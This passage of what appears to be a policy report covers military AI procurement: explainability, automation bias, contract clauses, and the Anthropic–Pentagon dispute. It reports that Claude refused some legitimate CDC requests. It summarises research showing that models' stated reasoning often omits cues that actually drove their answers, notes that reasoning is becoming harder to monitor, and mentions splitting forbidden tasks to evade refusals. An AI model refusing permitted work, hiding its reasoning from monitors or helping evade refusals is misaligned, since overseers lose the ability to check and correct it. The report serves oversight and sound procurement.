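> Within the stated operating envelope, the aid shall classify no more than 1 in 1,000 harmless ambiguous events as attacks and shall detect at least 99 in 100 simulated attacks. A team independent of the supplier shall demonstrate both rates with 95 per cent confidence, using data withheld from the supplier. Staff shall not report an attack as confirmed on the basis of the aid alone. Confirmation requires a sensor that works on a different physical principle, interpreted without the aid's model or output. With the aid switched off, staff shall be able to assess the original data in the time available. The ministry shall not connect any version of the aid that fails these tests.

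The first paragraph limits the supplier's product, and the second mostly limits the ministry's conduct. The supplier can fail only the first, so if the contract omitted the second, a compliant product could still become part of a dangerous warning system. The detection rate is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it depends on how closely the simulated attacks resemble a real one.

### What a buyer can get when it asks for explainability

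"Explainable" can refer to records that a supplier is able to provide or to an insight into the model that nobody can yet guarantee. A buyer should specify the records it wants:

- Logs. The system records each input, model version, output and operator decision. Testers pick 50 past recommendations at random and check that they can reconstruct all of them.
- Data records. JSP 936 requires a record of where data came from, from collection until the AI uses it, and information about a model's assumptions and known weaknesses.
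- Stated confidence. Of 1,000 answers that the system gives with 90 per cent confidence, about 900 should be correct under the stated conditions.
- Reproducible outputs. The same version, input and settings give the same result. This is harder with language models, which often select words partly at random, so the supplier may have to fix the settings and preserve the exact version.
- Interface tests. Operators use the actual display, and testers measure how many of the system's errors they catch.

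None of this guarantees a faithful account of why a large model gave a particular answer. When an officer asks a language model to explain an answer, the model produces more text, which may have little to do with the process behind the answer. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) describes an experiment in which models saw a series of multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models became more likely to choose A on a new question, but their explanations gave other reasons and did not mention the pattern. When cues of this kind pointed towards wrong answers, accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent across 13 kinds of task.

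Models that write out their reasoning before they answer have a similar problem. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested whether models acknowledged using hints that had been added to questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used about 25 per cent of the time, and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 did so 39 per cent of the time. Both models are now old, but the reasoning of newer ones is not necessarily easier to monitor. OpenAI stated in September 2026 that the reasoning of its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, had become harder to monitor.

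That statement matters to a buyer whose safeguards depend on staff or software reading a model's reasoning. An update could improve every performance score and still weaken those safeguards. The buyer should therefore test the monitoring after each update, for example by checking how many planted violations the monitors catch. It should also log an agent's actions, such as the files it opens and the networks it contacts, because those records don't depend on the model's own account.

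### Operators who trust the software too much

People tend to follow an automated recommendation even when other information contradicts it, and to overlook problems that the software has not flagged. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, studied this tendency, called automation bias, with 80 students in a simple flight simulator. Half had a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid responded correctly to 59 per cent of the events it failed to report, compared with 97 per cent for students without it. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time, although reliable instruments in front of them showed the error.

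A short introductory course on AI could make operators more trusting without making them better at spotting errors. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, in some cases with advice from an AI system or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were somewhat reluctant to trust it. Those with slightly more knowledge were prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable.

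Explanations don't reliably stop people from over-relying on AI. *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) compared people who saw AI recommendations with and without explanations on three tasks. Explanations made people more likely to accept the recommendation whether it was right or wrong. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested designs that interrupt the user. In an experiment with 199 people, some participants had to make their own decision before seeing the AI's advice, wait for the advice or ask for it. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with simple explanations, but participants liked the most effective ones least, and officers under fire may like them even less.

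*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) reports five studies in which a total of 731 people solved mazes with the help of a simulated AI. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the task was hard and the explanation made the answer much easier to check. A highlighted path through a maze lets the user see an error quickly, while a paragraph of text may take as long to check as the maze itself. In a targeting tool, the equivalent would be an older image of the same site beside the new one, so that the officer can see whether the object identified as a launcher has been parked outside a farm for years.

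Most participants in these experiments were civilians who faced no danger and made no decisions about killing. The effects could be much larger or smaller among trained officers, so a buyer should run its own test. It could give 40 officers 100 cases each, with errors planted in ten of them, and compare officers without the tool, officers with it, and officers who also see explanations. The supplier would pass only if officers with the tool caught at least 90 per cent of the planted errors and performed no worse overall than those without it. The pace should match operations, because an officer who catches every error when given five minutes may catch few in thirty seconds.

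Such a test still makes the tool look safer than it is, because officers who meet an error in every tenth case stay alert, while in service they might see one in a thousand. Airports deal with this problem by occasionally inserting a false image of a weapon into the X-ray pictures that security staff examine. A military could similarly insert test cases into routine shifts, provided that none can lead to a real strike. In missile warning, crews can also come to trust the aid too little. If it gives one false alarm a year, they will learn to dismiss its alarms, which will be the right response until there is an actual attack.

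### Whether tested reliability matters more than explanation

The Ministry of Defence's JSP 936 accepts that engineers may be unable to explain an individual decision, but argues that "what matters is the effectiveness and performance of these systems", which testing can establish. The experiments support much of this view. A convincing explanation can make an operator accept a wrong answer, while a measured error rate at least shows how often the system is wrong. Doctors also used aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked.

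But a test covers only the conditions that the testers thought of. A model that has learned to recognise launchers by the muddy tracks around them will pass every test in which those tracks are present. Tools that show which parts of an image influenced the model can reveal this flaw before an opponent finds it. Goussac and Boulanin point out that engineers struggle to find the cause of a failure without such insight. Relying on measured reliability also assumes that the buyer can run enough realistic trials. For vehicle recognition the buyer can, so a mandatory error rate should count for more than any explanation. Explanations should earn extra points only if the supplier shows that they help operators catch errors.

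A buyer of AI for nuclear warning should give the system less authority, because the buyer has too few realistic trials and cannot rely on the model's explanations of its own behavior.

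## What a military AI contract can require of the supplier

A buyer that has tested an AI product still needs a legal right to act on the results, for example by refusing a version that fails, repeating the tests when the supplier changes the software, or stopping payment. Those rights come mainly from eight kinds of contract clause.

| Clause | Trigger | Proof | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent testing | Delivery, and any later date the buyer picks | Results of the buyer's own tests on the version in service | Refuse that version |
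| Notice and retesting | A planned change to the model, its instructions or its filters | A description of the change and new test results | Keep the old version |
| Incident reporting | A dangerous error or near miss | A report on the cause, with the original records | Repair at the supplier's expense |
| Logs and audit | The buyer's request | Inputs, versions, outputs and operator decisions | Treat missing records as a breach |
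| Suspension and rollback | Any sign of danger, at the buyer's discretion | None before the buyer acts | Switch the system off or restore an earlier version |
| Duties for subcontractors | The supplier relies on another firm's model or service | That firm's signed terms or written assurance | Hold the main supplier responsible |
| Payment on acceptance | An invoice | A passed acceptance test | Withhold money |
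| Liability for false claims | A knowingly false statement made to get paid | Signed statements that investigators can compare with the records | Damages and termination |

### How US agencies made AI behaviour a contract term

The US government already has clauses about how an AI model should behave, although it wrote them for a political purpose. In July 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to buy only large language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agency spending, turned the order into purchasing rules in memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025).

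Under M-26-04, every new solicitation or order for a language model must include terms on both principles. Agencies must ask for an acceptable use policy, guidance for users, a way to report bad outputs, and a summary of the model, system or data. Depending on the planned use, they can also ask for the model's standing instructions, the kinds of output its filters block, and the results of bias tests. Agencies should describe the relevant requirements as material to eligibility and payment, which helps them terminate the contract for default if a supplier refuses to correct a violation.

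The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) contains a complete clause for handling a supplier's failure to comply. The clause also covers contracts of the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains US nuclear weapons. If officials reasonably determine that a supplier has materially failed to comply, they can send a written notice. The supplier then has a set period to submit and carry out a correction plan at its own expense. If it doesn't, the department can withhold payment, suspend functions of the system, record the failure in the supplier's performance evaluations or terminate the contract.

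The Pentagon's templates of 20 October 2026 follow the same pattern. According to MeriTalk, suppliers have 15 business days to answer a written notice of an apparent violation, and compliance is a material requirement that extends to subcontractors. Officials may adapt the wording to the complexity and risk of a purchase. The Vanguard USA (2026) reports that the memo went to acquisition leaders in the Army, Navy and Air Force, and to the Special Operations and Cyber Commands.

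The templates show that a military can attach a deadline and a penalty to an AI model's behaviour. The Pentagon had less to enforce in 2020, when it tried to put its new ethical principles for AI into a tender, because words such as "traceable" and "governable" do not define failure or its consequences. "Neutral" is hardly more precise, but the 2026 texts set out a procedure for deciding disputes about it.

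These rules may not cover the systems that matter most for global catastrophic risk. M-26-04 is not binding for national security systems, though it encourages agencies to apply it to them where practicable. The Department of Energy also excludes national security systems, along with management and operating contracts, the type under which private organisations run the nuclear weapons laboratories. It is unclear how the Pentagon's templates treat national security systems.

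### The General Services Administration's clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that many US agencies buy through. Its 2026 AI clause mainly protects government data, but it also covers testing, updates, incidents and suspension. GSA rewrote the clause twice within the year.

GSA's March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), gave the government an irrevocable licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose". It also barred the system from refusing a request because of the supplier's "discretionary policies", although the supplier did not have to retrain the model. The June draft narrowed the licence to the purposes and work defined in the contract or order (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026, *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*). An agency that bought a model to summarise supply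 reports would have no licence under that contract to use it for targeting. The June draft kept the rule against refusals.

GSA issued the final version of its AI contract clause on 28 September, effective 19 October, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). The clause is a "class deviation", which GSA can use immediately while it prepares a formal rule. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, points out that the clause overrides any conflicting supplier policy or terms of service. It could therefore override a safety limit that exists only in the supplier's own policy. If a military buyer wants a model to refuse to select nuclear targets, the contract should require that refusal.

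The Pentagon has moved towards contracts that permit broader use of AI. Its January 2026 strategy, as quoted in R Street's *Tech leader*, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, told WashingtonExec (2026) that a standard term like this changes the bargaining position, because oversight becomes "something the government must justify adding". She expects it to affect audit rights, data rights and testing duties. A buyer can still demand tests under a broad licence, but a contracting officer in a hurry may not ask for anything beyond the standard text.

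### Testing, updates and incidents

GSA's final clause lets the government run automated assessments of a model for safety and other qualities. Under the drafts, agencies could use their own benchmarks and keep them secret, so a supplier could not train its model to pass them. The March draft also required suppliers to provide tools for testing the production system, which matters because instructions and filters can change how a model behaves.

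A buyer's right to test is of little use without good tests. FAS's *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* warns that the Pentagon lacks standardised, comprehensive benchmarks for AI safety. *Governance as a "Blocker"*, a legal commentary on the January strategy, describes a new Pentagon Barrier Removal Board that can waive testing and contracting steps. The contract should therefore make passing a test a condition of use, though a board or senior official could still try to amend that clause.

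Suppliers also resist giving testers full access. The June draft confirmed that suppliers need not disclose source code, weights or trade secrets. Without that access, testers can observe how a model responds but cannot search its internal workings for a hidden flaw. For a dangerous application, a military could ask to have its own experts examine the weights on the supplier's premises without taking a copy.

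Suppliers should give notice of an update early enough for the buyer to retest the product. The June draft required 30 days' notice before a planned material change, such as replacing the model. It also gave suppliers seven days to report any change that weakens safety guardrails, increases bias or degrades performance, and the final version keeps a seven-day deadline. In the June draft, the seven days started when the supplier identified the change, so the buyer could receive the notice after the new version was in use. A supplier that never tested for degradation might not identify it. Thirty days' notice also conflicts with the Pentagon's aim of deploying models within 30 days of their public release, unless the supplier gives notice before the release.

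The contract has to require notice of an update and also keep the new version out of service until it passes the buyer's tests, because notice alone does not stop the update.

Incident clauses often cover the wrong incidents. Under GSA's final clause, a supplier must report a security incident within 72 hours if it may affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of government data. An air-defence model that mistakes an airliner for a missile may leave all the data intact, so the supplier would probably not have to report the error under this rule. MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* describes another 72-hour duty for material violations of the clause, but the period begins only when the supplier has "actual knowledge" of a violation.

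A military contract should define an incident by what the system did, and include near misses that harm nobody. Suppliers have a strong reason not to report these, because the buyer may never find out. One remedy is to waive penalties for honest errors that suppliers report promptly and impose severe penalties for hiding them. Several proposed laws would require some AI incident reports whatever the contract says.

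### Records, suspension and subcontractors

If a system works in intermediate steps, GSA's final clause requires it to summarize the steps it records, but not to explain the model's internal reasoning. That limit is sensible because such explanations are unreliable.

The data rules are less suitable for investigating a military accident. The June draft required audit logs that track activity without capturing the government's data. The final version excludes logs and metadata from its definition of government-owned outputs. These rules protect privacy and commercial secrets, but an investigator can't reconstruct a wrong recommendation without the model's inputs. A military buyer should keep a complete record on its own servers and state in the contract that it owns this record.

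The government's right to suspend a model became stronger during drafting. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that the June draft allowed suspension until the supplier had dealt with performance problems, while the final clause allows it "at any time". Commanders may still hesitate to switch off a tool their headquarters needs that night.

Rollback is another option, but only if the earlier version still exists. A supplier that runs its model as an online service may already have retired that version. The March draft asked suppliers to make a reasonable effort to offer access to a major new version for 30 days before retiring the old one. An agency could compare the two versions in that time, but the draft gave it no right to keep the old one.

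Duties for subcontractors matter because the firm that signs the contract often did not build the model. The Department of Energy's clause applies to subcontractors at every tier. GSA's June draft assigned duties to developers, operators, integrators and service providers, and suppliers objected. The industry association PSC (2026) called the obligations unworkable for developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Those developers may not know that a defence contractor is using their model. Nvidia argued that obligations should "follow the data, not the model's authorship".

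GSA largely accepted Nvidia's argument. Under the final clause, the duties apply only to subcontractors that handle government data. That limit makes sense for protecting data but not for controlling a model's behaviour. If a model runs on a military's own classified servers, its developer may never handle the data, yet the developer's next update could change every recommendation the model makes. Clauses meant to reduce catastrophic risk should apply to every firm that can change how the system behaves.

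The main supplier remains responsible in any case, but it may lack the information it needs. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) warns that a company integrating someone else's model may depend on the provider to report changes and security incidents. If no developer will agree to report them, the company should not promise such reports to the military.

### Payment and false claims

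Under the Department of Energy's clause, the government is obliged to accept and pay for deliverables only if the supplier complies. This gives the buyer leverage when it pays for each version or milestone, but much less when it has paid for a year's subscription in advance, or when the whole price depends on a single acceptance test and the supplier then updates the product every month. Spreading payments over the life of the contract leaves the buyer some money to withhold.

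Withholding payment also may not cover the larger costs of a failure. A ministry that removes a model may have to retrain staff, rebuild software connections and move its data. GSA's March draft made suppliers liable for reasonable decommissioning costs if an agency terminated the contract for violations of the unbiased AI principles. The final clause caps the liability after a termination for cause at 25 per cent of the affected order.

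Under the US False Claims Act, a contractor that knowingly makes a false claim for payment can owe three times the government's loss, plus penalties. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, so a supplier could be liable if it certified that a model had passed a safety test without checking whether anyone had run the test.

The false statement must also be material, meaning that it could influence the decision to pay. Labeling requirements as material, as M-26-04 advises, helps to show this but is not conclusive, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016) that a government cannot make a requirement material just by calling it a condition of payment. If officials knowingly keep paying despite a violation, that is strong evidence that the requirement was not material. A Pentagon office that knowingly kept paying for a model that had failed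 its safety test would therefore weaken its own case. The act also does not punish honest failure, so it can supplement a performance requirement but not replace one.

### The same procedure for catastrophic risk

A military could replace "ideological neutrality" in these clauses with a rule about behaviour relevant to catastrophic risk. For example, the contract could state that a targeting model "shall not recommend any site on the protected list", or that a cyber agent "shall not enter any network outside its authorised list". The supplier would have to disclose the conditions in which the system broke the rule in tests. Users would report violations, and the contract would set a deadline for correcting them.

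Some parts of the procedure would have to change because a lack of user complaints is poor evidence that a military model is safe. Users can usually see that an answer is politically slanted, but a model might recommend a forbidden target only once in a million requests, or only after an opponent has manipulated the data. The supplier therefore has to provide most of the proof before the military uses the system, from tests that try to provoke the violation.

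The response deadline would also need to work differently. Fifteen business days may be reasonable for fixing a biased answer, but a headquarters cannot wait three weeks to find out why its software recommended an attack on a nuclear warning radar. It should be able to suspend the software at once, and the supplier could then have 15 business days to explain the fault.

GSA's revisions also show how easily suppliers can get a vague standard softened. Several commenters objected to the term "unbiased AI principles", and by September it had mostly disappeared. The final clause only requires "reasonable efforts" to make the model accurate and objective. A supplier could meet that standard and still deliver a model that recommends protected sites as targets. The clause should instead require that the system not recommend them. Few developers could honestly guarantee this for a language model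 alone, but a separate filter that checks every recommendation against a list of protected sites could come much closer.

M-26-04 also expires after two years unless the OMB director extends it. Clauses in signed contracts may last longer, but agencies would no longer have to include them in new contracts. Limits meant to prevent catastrophe should not depend on the memo being renewed.

To rule out a use, a contract must also restrict the buyer, for example by barring it from connecting the targeting model to an automatic firing system. The US clauses above mostly regulate the supplier.

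### Fast purchases and scarce suppliers

Standard clauses protect a buyer only if they are in the agreement, and some of the Pentagon's faster routes do not include them automatically.

In a commercial solutions opening, the Pentagon describes a problem and invites companies to propose products that already exist or need some adaptation. Companies usually start with a short pitch, and officials negotiate with the most promising ones. This process attracts firms that would not answer a tender hundreds of pages long. But if the original notice contains no safety requirements, officials have to raise them in negotiations, after they have found a product they want.

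An other transaction agreement is legally binding, but it is not an ordinary procurement contract, so most federal procurement rules and their standard clauses do not apply to it. The parties negotiate the terms themselves, so they can agree on better testing and rollback rights than any template provides, or leave these rights out. The Pentagon often uses such agreements for prototypes. If it chose the supplier competitively and the prototype succeeds, it can move to production without another competition. A safety term left out because it seemed unnecessary for ten prototypes may then still be missing when the military buys thousands.

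The Defense Innovation Unit, which led the Replicator initiative, used commercial solutions openings to find software for coordinating large groups of drones. Directive 3000.09 governs the Pentagon's own decisions and does not oblige a software company to report a near miss or keep an old version available, so officials have to write those duties into each agreement. A one-page list of mandatory safety terms for every procurement route, including prototypes, would take little time.

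A harder problem is that few companies build the most capable general-purpose models, and fewer can run them on classified networks. M-26-04 acknowledges that an agency buying through a reseller depends on the original developer's willingness to cooperate. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia all objected to GSA's June draft. The final clause narrowed subcontractors' duties and relaxed the standard for model behaviour. These changes show that large suppliers help shape the terms meant to bind them, but they are not clear evidence that the government gave in, because some of them corrected real drafting problems.

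A threat to terminate a contract is credible only if the military can manage without the product. The June draft required suppliers to let agencies export their data in open formats, which makes switching easier. A defence ministry could also keep a second model tested and ready, and have crews practise without AI. Both cost money, but without them the ministry may have to accept an update it distrusts because the alternative is no system. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over supplier-set limits shows that it has more leverage than most buyers, but it has used that leverage to remove limits.

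### Five clauses for an air-defence headquarters

Suppose a ministry buys a model that combines radar tracks, flight plans and transponder signals to label each aircraft and recommend which ones to engage. An officer decides whether to engage. The following clauses are illustrations written for this report, and no government has adopted them.

A contract for an AI system that labels aircraft can require the ministry to test each version, as configured for the headquarters, on 3,000 civilian flights and 1,000 simulated attacks that the supplier has not seen. At least 300 of the civilian flights must have jammed signals, and the ministry must reject a version that labels any civilian flight hostile or misses more than 20 attacks. The supplier must give 30 days' notice before it changes the model, its instructions, its filters or its data sources, and no change may enter service until the new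 version passes the same tests. A party that learns that the system has labelled a civilian or friendly aircraft hostile must tell the other within 12 hours, even if nobody fired, and the supplier must explain the cause within 15 business days. The system must record every input, version, label and operator decision on servers that the ministry owns. The ministry may suspend the system at any time, and the supplier must keep the last accepted version ready and restore it within one hour on request. The ministry must pay one fifth of each quarterly fee only after the supplier certifies, accurately, that it has met these requirements. The supplier must also obtain the same commitments from every firm that can change the system's behaviour.

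A real contract would need an exception for urgent security fixes. GSA's June draft, for example, required immediate notice of emergency changes instead of 30 days' notice.

Suppose the model's developer shortens the time the software waits for a transponder reply, considers this a minor improvement and does not tell the Supplier. Two nights later, jamming near the border delays the reply from an airliner belonging to a nuclear-armed neighbour. The system labels the airliner hostile and recommends firing. The duty officer telephones civilian air traffic control, learns that the aircraft is an airliner and holds fire.

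Clause 3 makes this a reportable incident, whereas under a clause limited to data security, the headquarters and the Supplier might treat it as a routine error. The officer's staff check the record and find a version number that the Ministry never accepted. They ask for a rollback, and within an hour the headquarters is running the earlier version again.

The changed version then passes the Ministry's test, but it could still be dangerous. A version that mislabels one jammed airliner in 200 would get through the test's 300 jammed flights without an error about 22 per cent of the time, so the Ministry should add many more jammed flights to its test set. The Supplier is in breach because clause 2 prohibits untested changes in service, regardless of how well they perform later. If the contract contained only the performance test, the Supplier could argue that the product met its requirements.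 Under clause 2, the Ministry can withhold a fifth of the quarter's fee.

The Supplier would argue that it did not know about the change. But Clause 5 required it to obtain the developer's commitment to give notice. If the Supplier never obtained that commitment, it is at fault; otherwise, it can claim against the developer. If the Supplier had already certified that nothing had changed without first asking the developer, that might amount to reckless disregard under the False Claims Act.

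The officer's phone call kept the airliner from being shot down, but none of the five clauses required that call. The Ministry has to require it in the headquarters' own orders and give the officer enough time to make it.

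## Limits on use set by suppliers, and the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Most clauses in military AI contracts bind the supplier, but suppliers can also try to limit how the military uses their products. They can write limits into the contract, train the model to refuse certain tasks, or keep control of the servers and updates. Anthropic relied on contract wording and training, and in March 2026 the Pentagon excluded its products from defence work.

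### Three places for a limit, and how each can fail

A usage policy is the part of an agreement that lists what the customer may not do with the product. It can prohibit uses by their purpose, such as watching a whole population, even though software can rarely detect that purpose. But the supplier may never learn of a breach. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls Anthropic's policy for Pentagon work "a purely contractual limit", because the company could not enforce it technically and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model. The buyer can also refuse to sign, or insist on a standard clause that overrides the policy, as the General Services Administration's clause does.

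A model trained to refuse certain requests will still do so on a classified network that the supplier cannot see, but it can judge only the text and images it receives. When asked to find trucks in a photograph, it can't detect whether the answer will go to an officer or an automatic firing system. Users can sometimes avoid a refusal by splitting a forbidden task into harmless-looking parts. The model may also refuse legitimate work. In 2025, Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, which was using the commercial version instead of a government one. Training is therefore better suited to blocking dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a nerve agent, than to blocking uses that are dangerous only in a particular setting.

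A supplier that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, filter requests and cut off a customer. The supplier loses most of that control when it hands over a copy for a classified network. According to unrebutted evidence in the California case, Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. The company could decline to deliver the next version, but the old one would keep working. If a supplier keeps control, the military has to depend on the company's servers and goodwill during combat.

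### Claude under a government usage policy

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In March 2025, the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Anthropic's usage policy for this work was looser than its commercial one. By January 2026 it allowed foreign intelligence analysis, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

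The Pentagon did not treat these prohibitions as a danger at the time. Its security agency granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 its AI office awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The California court found no sign that the Pentagon had raised a supply chain concern about Anthropic before the end of February 2026.

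The disagreement began in autumn 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare.

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth extended the demand to every supplier. His AI strategy memorandum required an "any lawful use" term in any Pentagon contract for AI services, under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism".

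### How the talks broke down

From December to early March, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft terms with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei defended the limit on autonomous warfare by arguing that Claude could not yet carry it out reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could do. He defended the limit on surveillance by arguing that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

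Michael later declared that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a red line. If so, the limit was conditional, and a company executive could waive it. This is the weakest part of Anthropic's position, since no commander could rely on such a call during an attack. An absolute ban would have given the company no role in individual operations.

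Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". But he gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second implies that it is essential to it.

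Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and others. Hegseth then announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. The government later conceded that no statute supported this restriction.

On 4 March, Anthropic received formal notices, dated the previous day, under two statutes. That morning, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

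### Two cases and two results

Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* explains why the dispute went to two courts. One designation relied on section 4713 of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which sends challenges directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. The other relied on section 3252 of the military procurement code. Anthropic filed a civil suit in California to challenge that designation and the orders that Trump and Hegseth had announced online.

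In March, Judge Rita Lin in California suspended both orders and the section 3252 designation. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the section 4713 designation, without deciding whether it was lawful. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against court interference in how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war. According to Foretek's *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (2026), the Pentagon reaffirmed its decision on 3 June, and Anthropic filed a second petition, which the court joined to the first.

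Lin gave her final ruling on 27 August, mostly in Anthropic's favour. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism, had denied it a chance to respond beforehand, and had misused section 3252. Under the ruling, the Pentagon can still end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means.

On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the Pentagon in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding that continued use of Claude posed a national security risk. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

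### Why the courts differed

The statutes define a supply chain risk in different words.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party may do | Sabotage, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or otherwise "subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise "manipulate" a product |
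| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Does it require hostile intent? | Yes | No, according to the majority |
| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld |

Lin read section 3252 as aimed at covert acts and hacking. She wrote that a supplier does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms, even if the Pentagon finds it stubborn.

According to Anthropic's later petition, the D.C. majority took "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control". On this reading, Anthropic manipulates Claude's design by training it not to perform some tasks. National Law Review reports that the majority accepted Lin's conclusion about the company's motives as reasonable. The majority held only that section 4713 does not require a bad motive.

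Henderson applied a common rule of interpretation, under which a general word at the end of a list takes its meaning from the words before it. After "sabotage" and "maliciously", she argued, "manipulate" should cover only subversive or deceptive acts. The majority's reading makes those earlier words nearly redundant. A difficulty for Henderson's reading is that Congress wrote "any person" in 2018, where the older law said "an adversary".

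Statutory wording explains only part of the split between the courts, which also disagreed about the Constitution on largely the same facts. In his four-page risk memorandum, Michael complained about both Anthropic's terms of service and its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin treated the complaint about the press as evidence of retaliation, and saw the "very close" email as a sign that the Pentagon did not really fear sabotage. The D.C. majority concluded that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, noting that officials had put up with years of the company's advocacy and had kept negotiating.

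The courts also gave different weight to alternatives. The law requires the secretary to find that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Lin found no discussion of such measures in the record. The D.C. majority accepted that the Pentagon could prefer a "clean break" to a slow review of every system that used Claude.

Katsas and Lin also differ on the use of Claude in an overseas military operation. Katsas relied on a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms barred this use, a dispute that left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would perform. In Lin's account, an unnamed Anthropic executive questioned the use in a remark to a software vendor but took no further action, and Amodei then confirmed that the company had no objection. Such a remark would still worry a commander, but it is weak evidence that Anthropic would interfere with an operation.

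### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the panel or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* quotes Anthropic's argument that the majority turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor". Seventeen former national security officials backed the request a week later. Foretek (2026) reported for Law360 that the government opposed it on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance.

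According to National Law Review, the majority's reasoning could apply to software providers that can cut off customers for not paying or that can push updates. The Pentagon may never designate such firms, but the legal question matters to all of them.

*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026, in *Lawfare*) predicts that the full court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are thin evidence for a forecast, and full-court rehearings are rare. No decision on the petition had appeared by late November.

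Both rulings stand for now. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of its contractors' defence work. The ban applies to contractors through a clause that forbids using the excluded product "as part of the performance of the contract". It is unclear whether this covers uses such as an accounting tool that runs on Claude, so some contractors may drop Anthropic's products altogether. Anthropic estimates its lost business at billions of dollars, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*.

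### What OpenAI and Google agreed to

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic and later published extracts, which allow the Pentagon to use the system for all lawful purposes. OpenAI also named three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. But the published term on weapons prohibits the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. A few days later, OpenAI added a term against intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans.

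Google's terms under the Pentagon's 1 May agreements for "lawful operational use" are less public. The Information reported in April that Google's classified contract describes the system as not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. The contract reportedly gives Google no right to veto lawful operations and requires it to help adjust its safety filters if the government asks.

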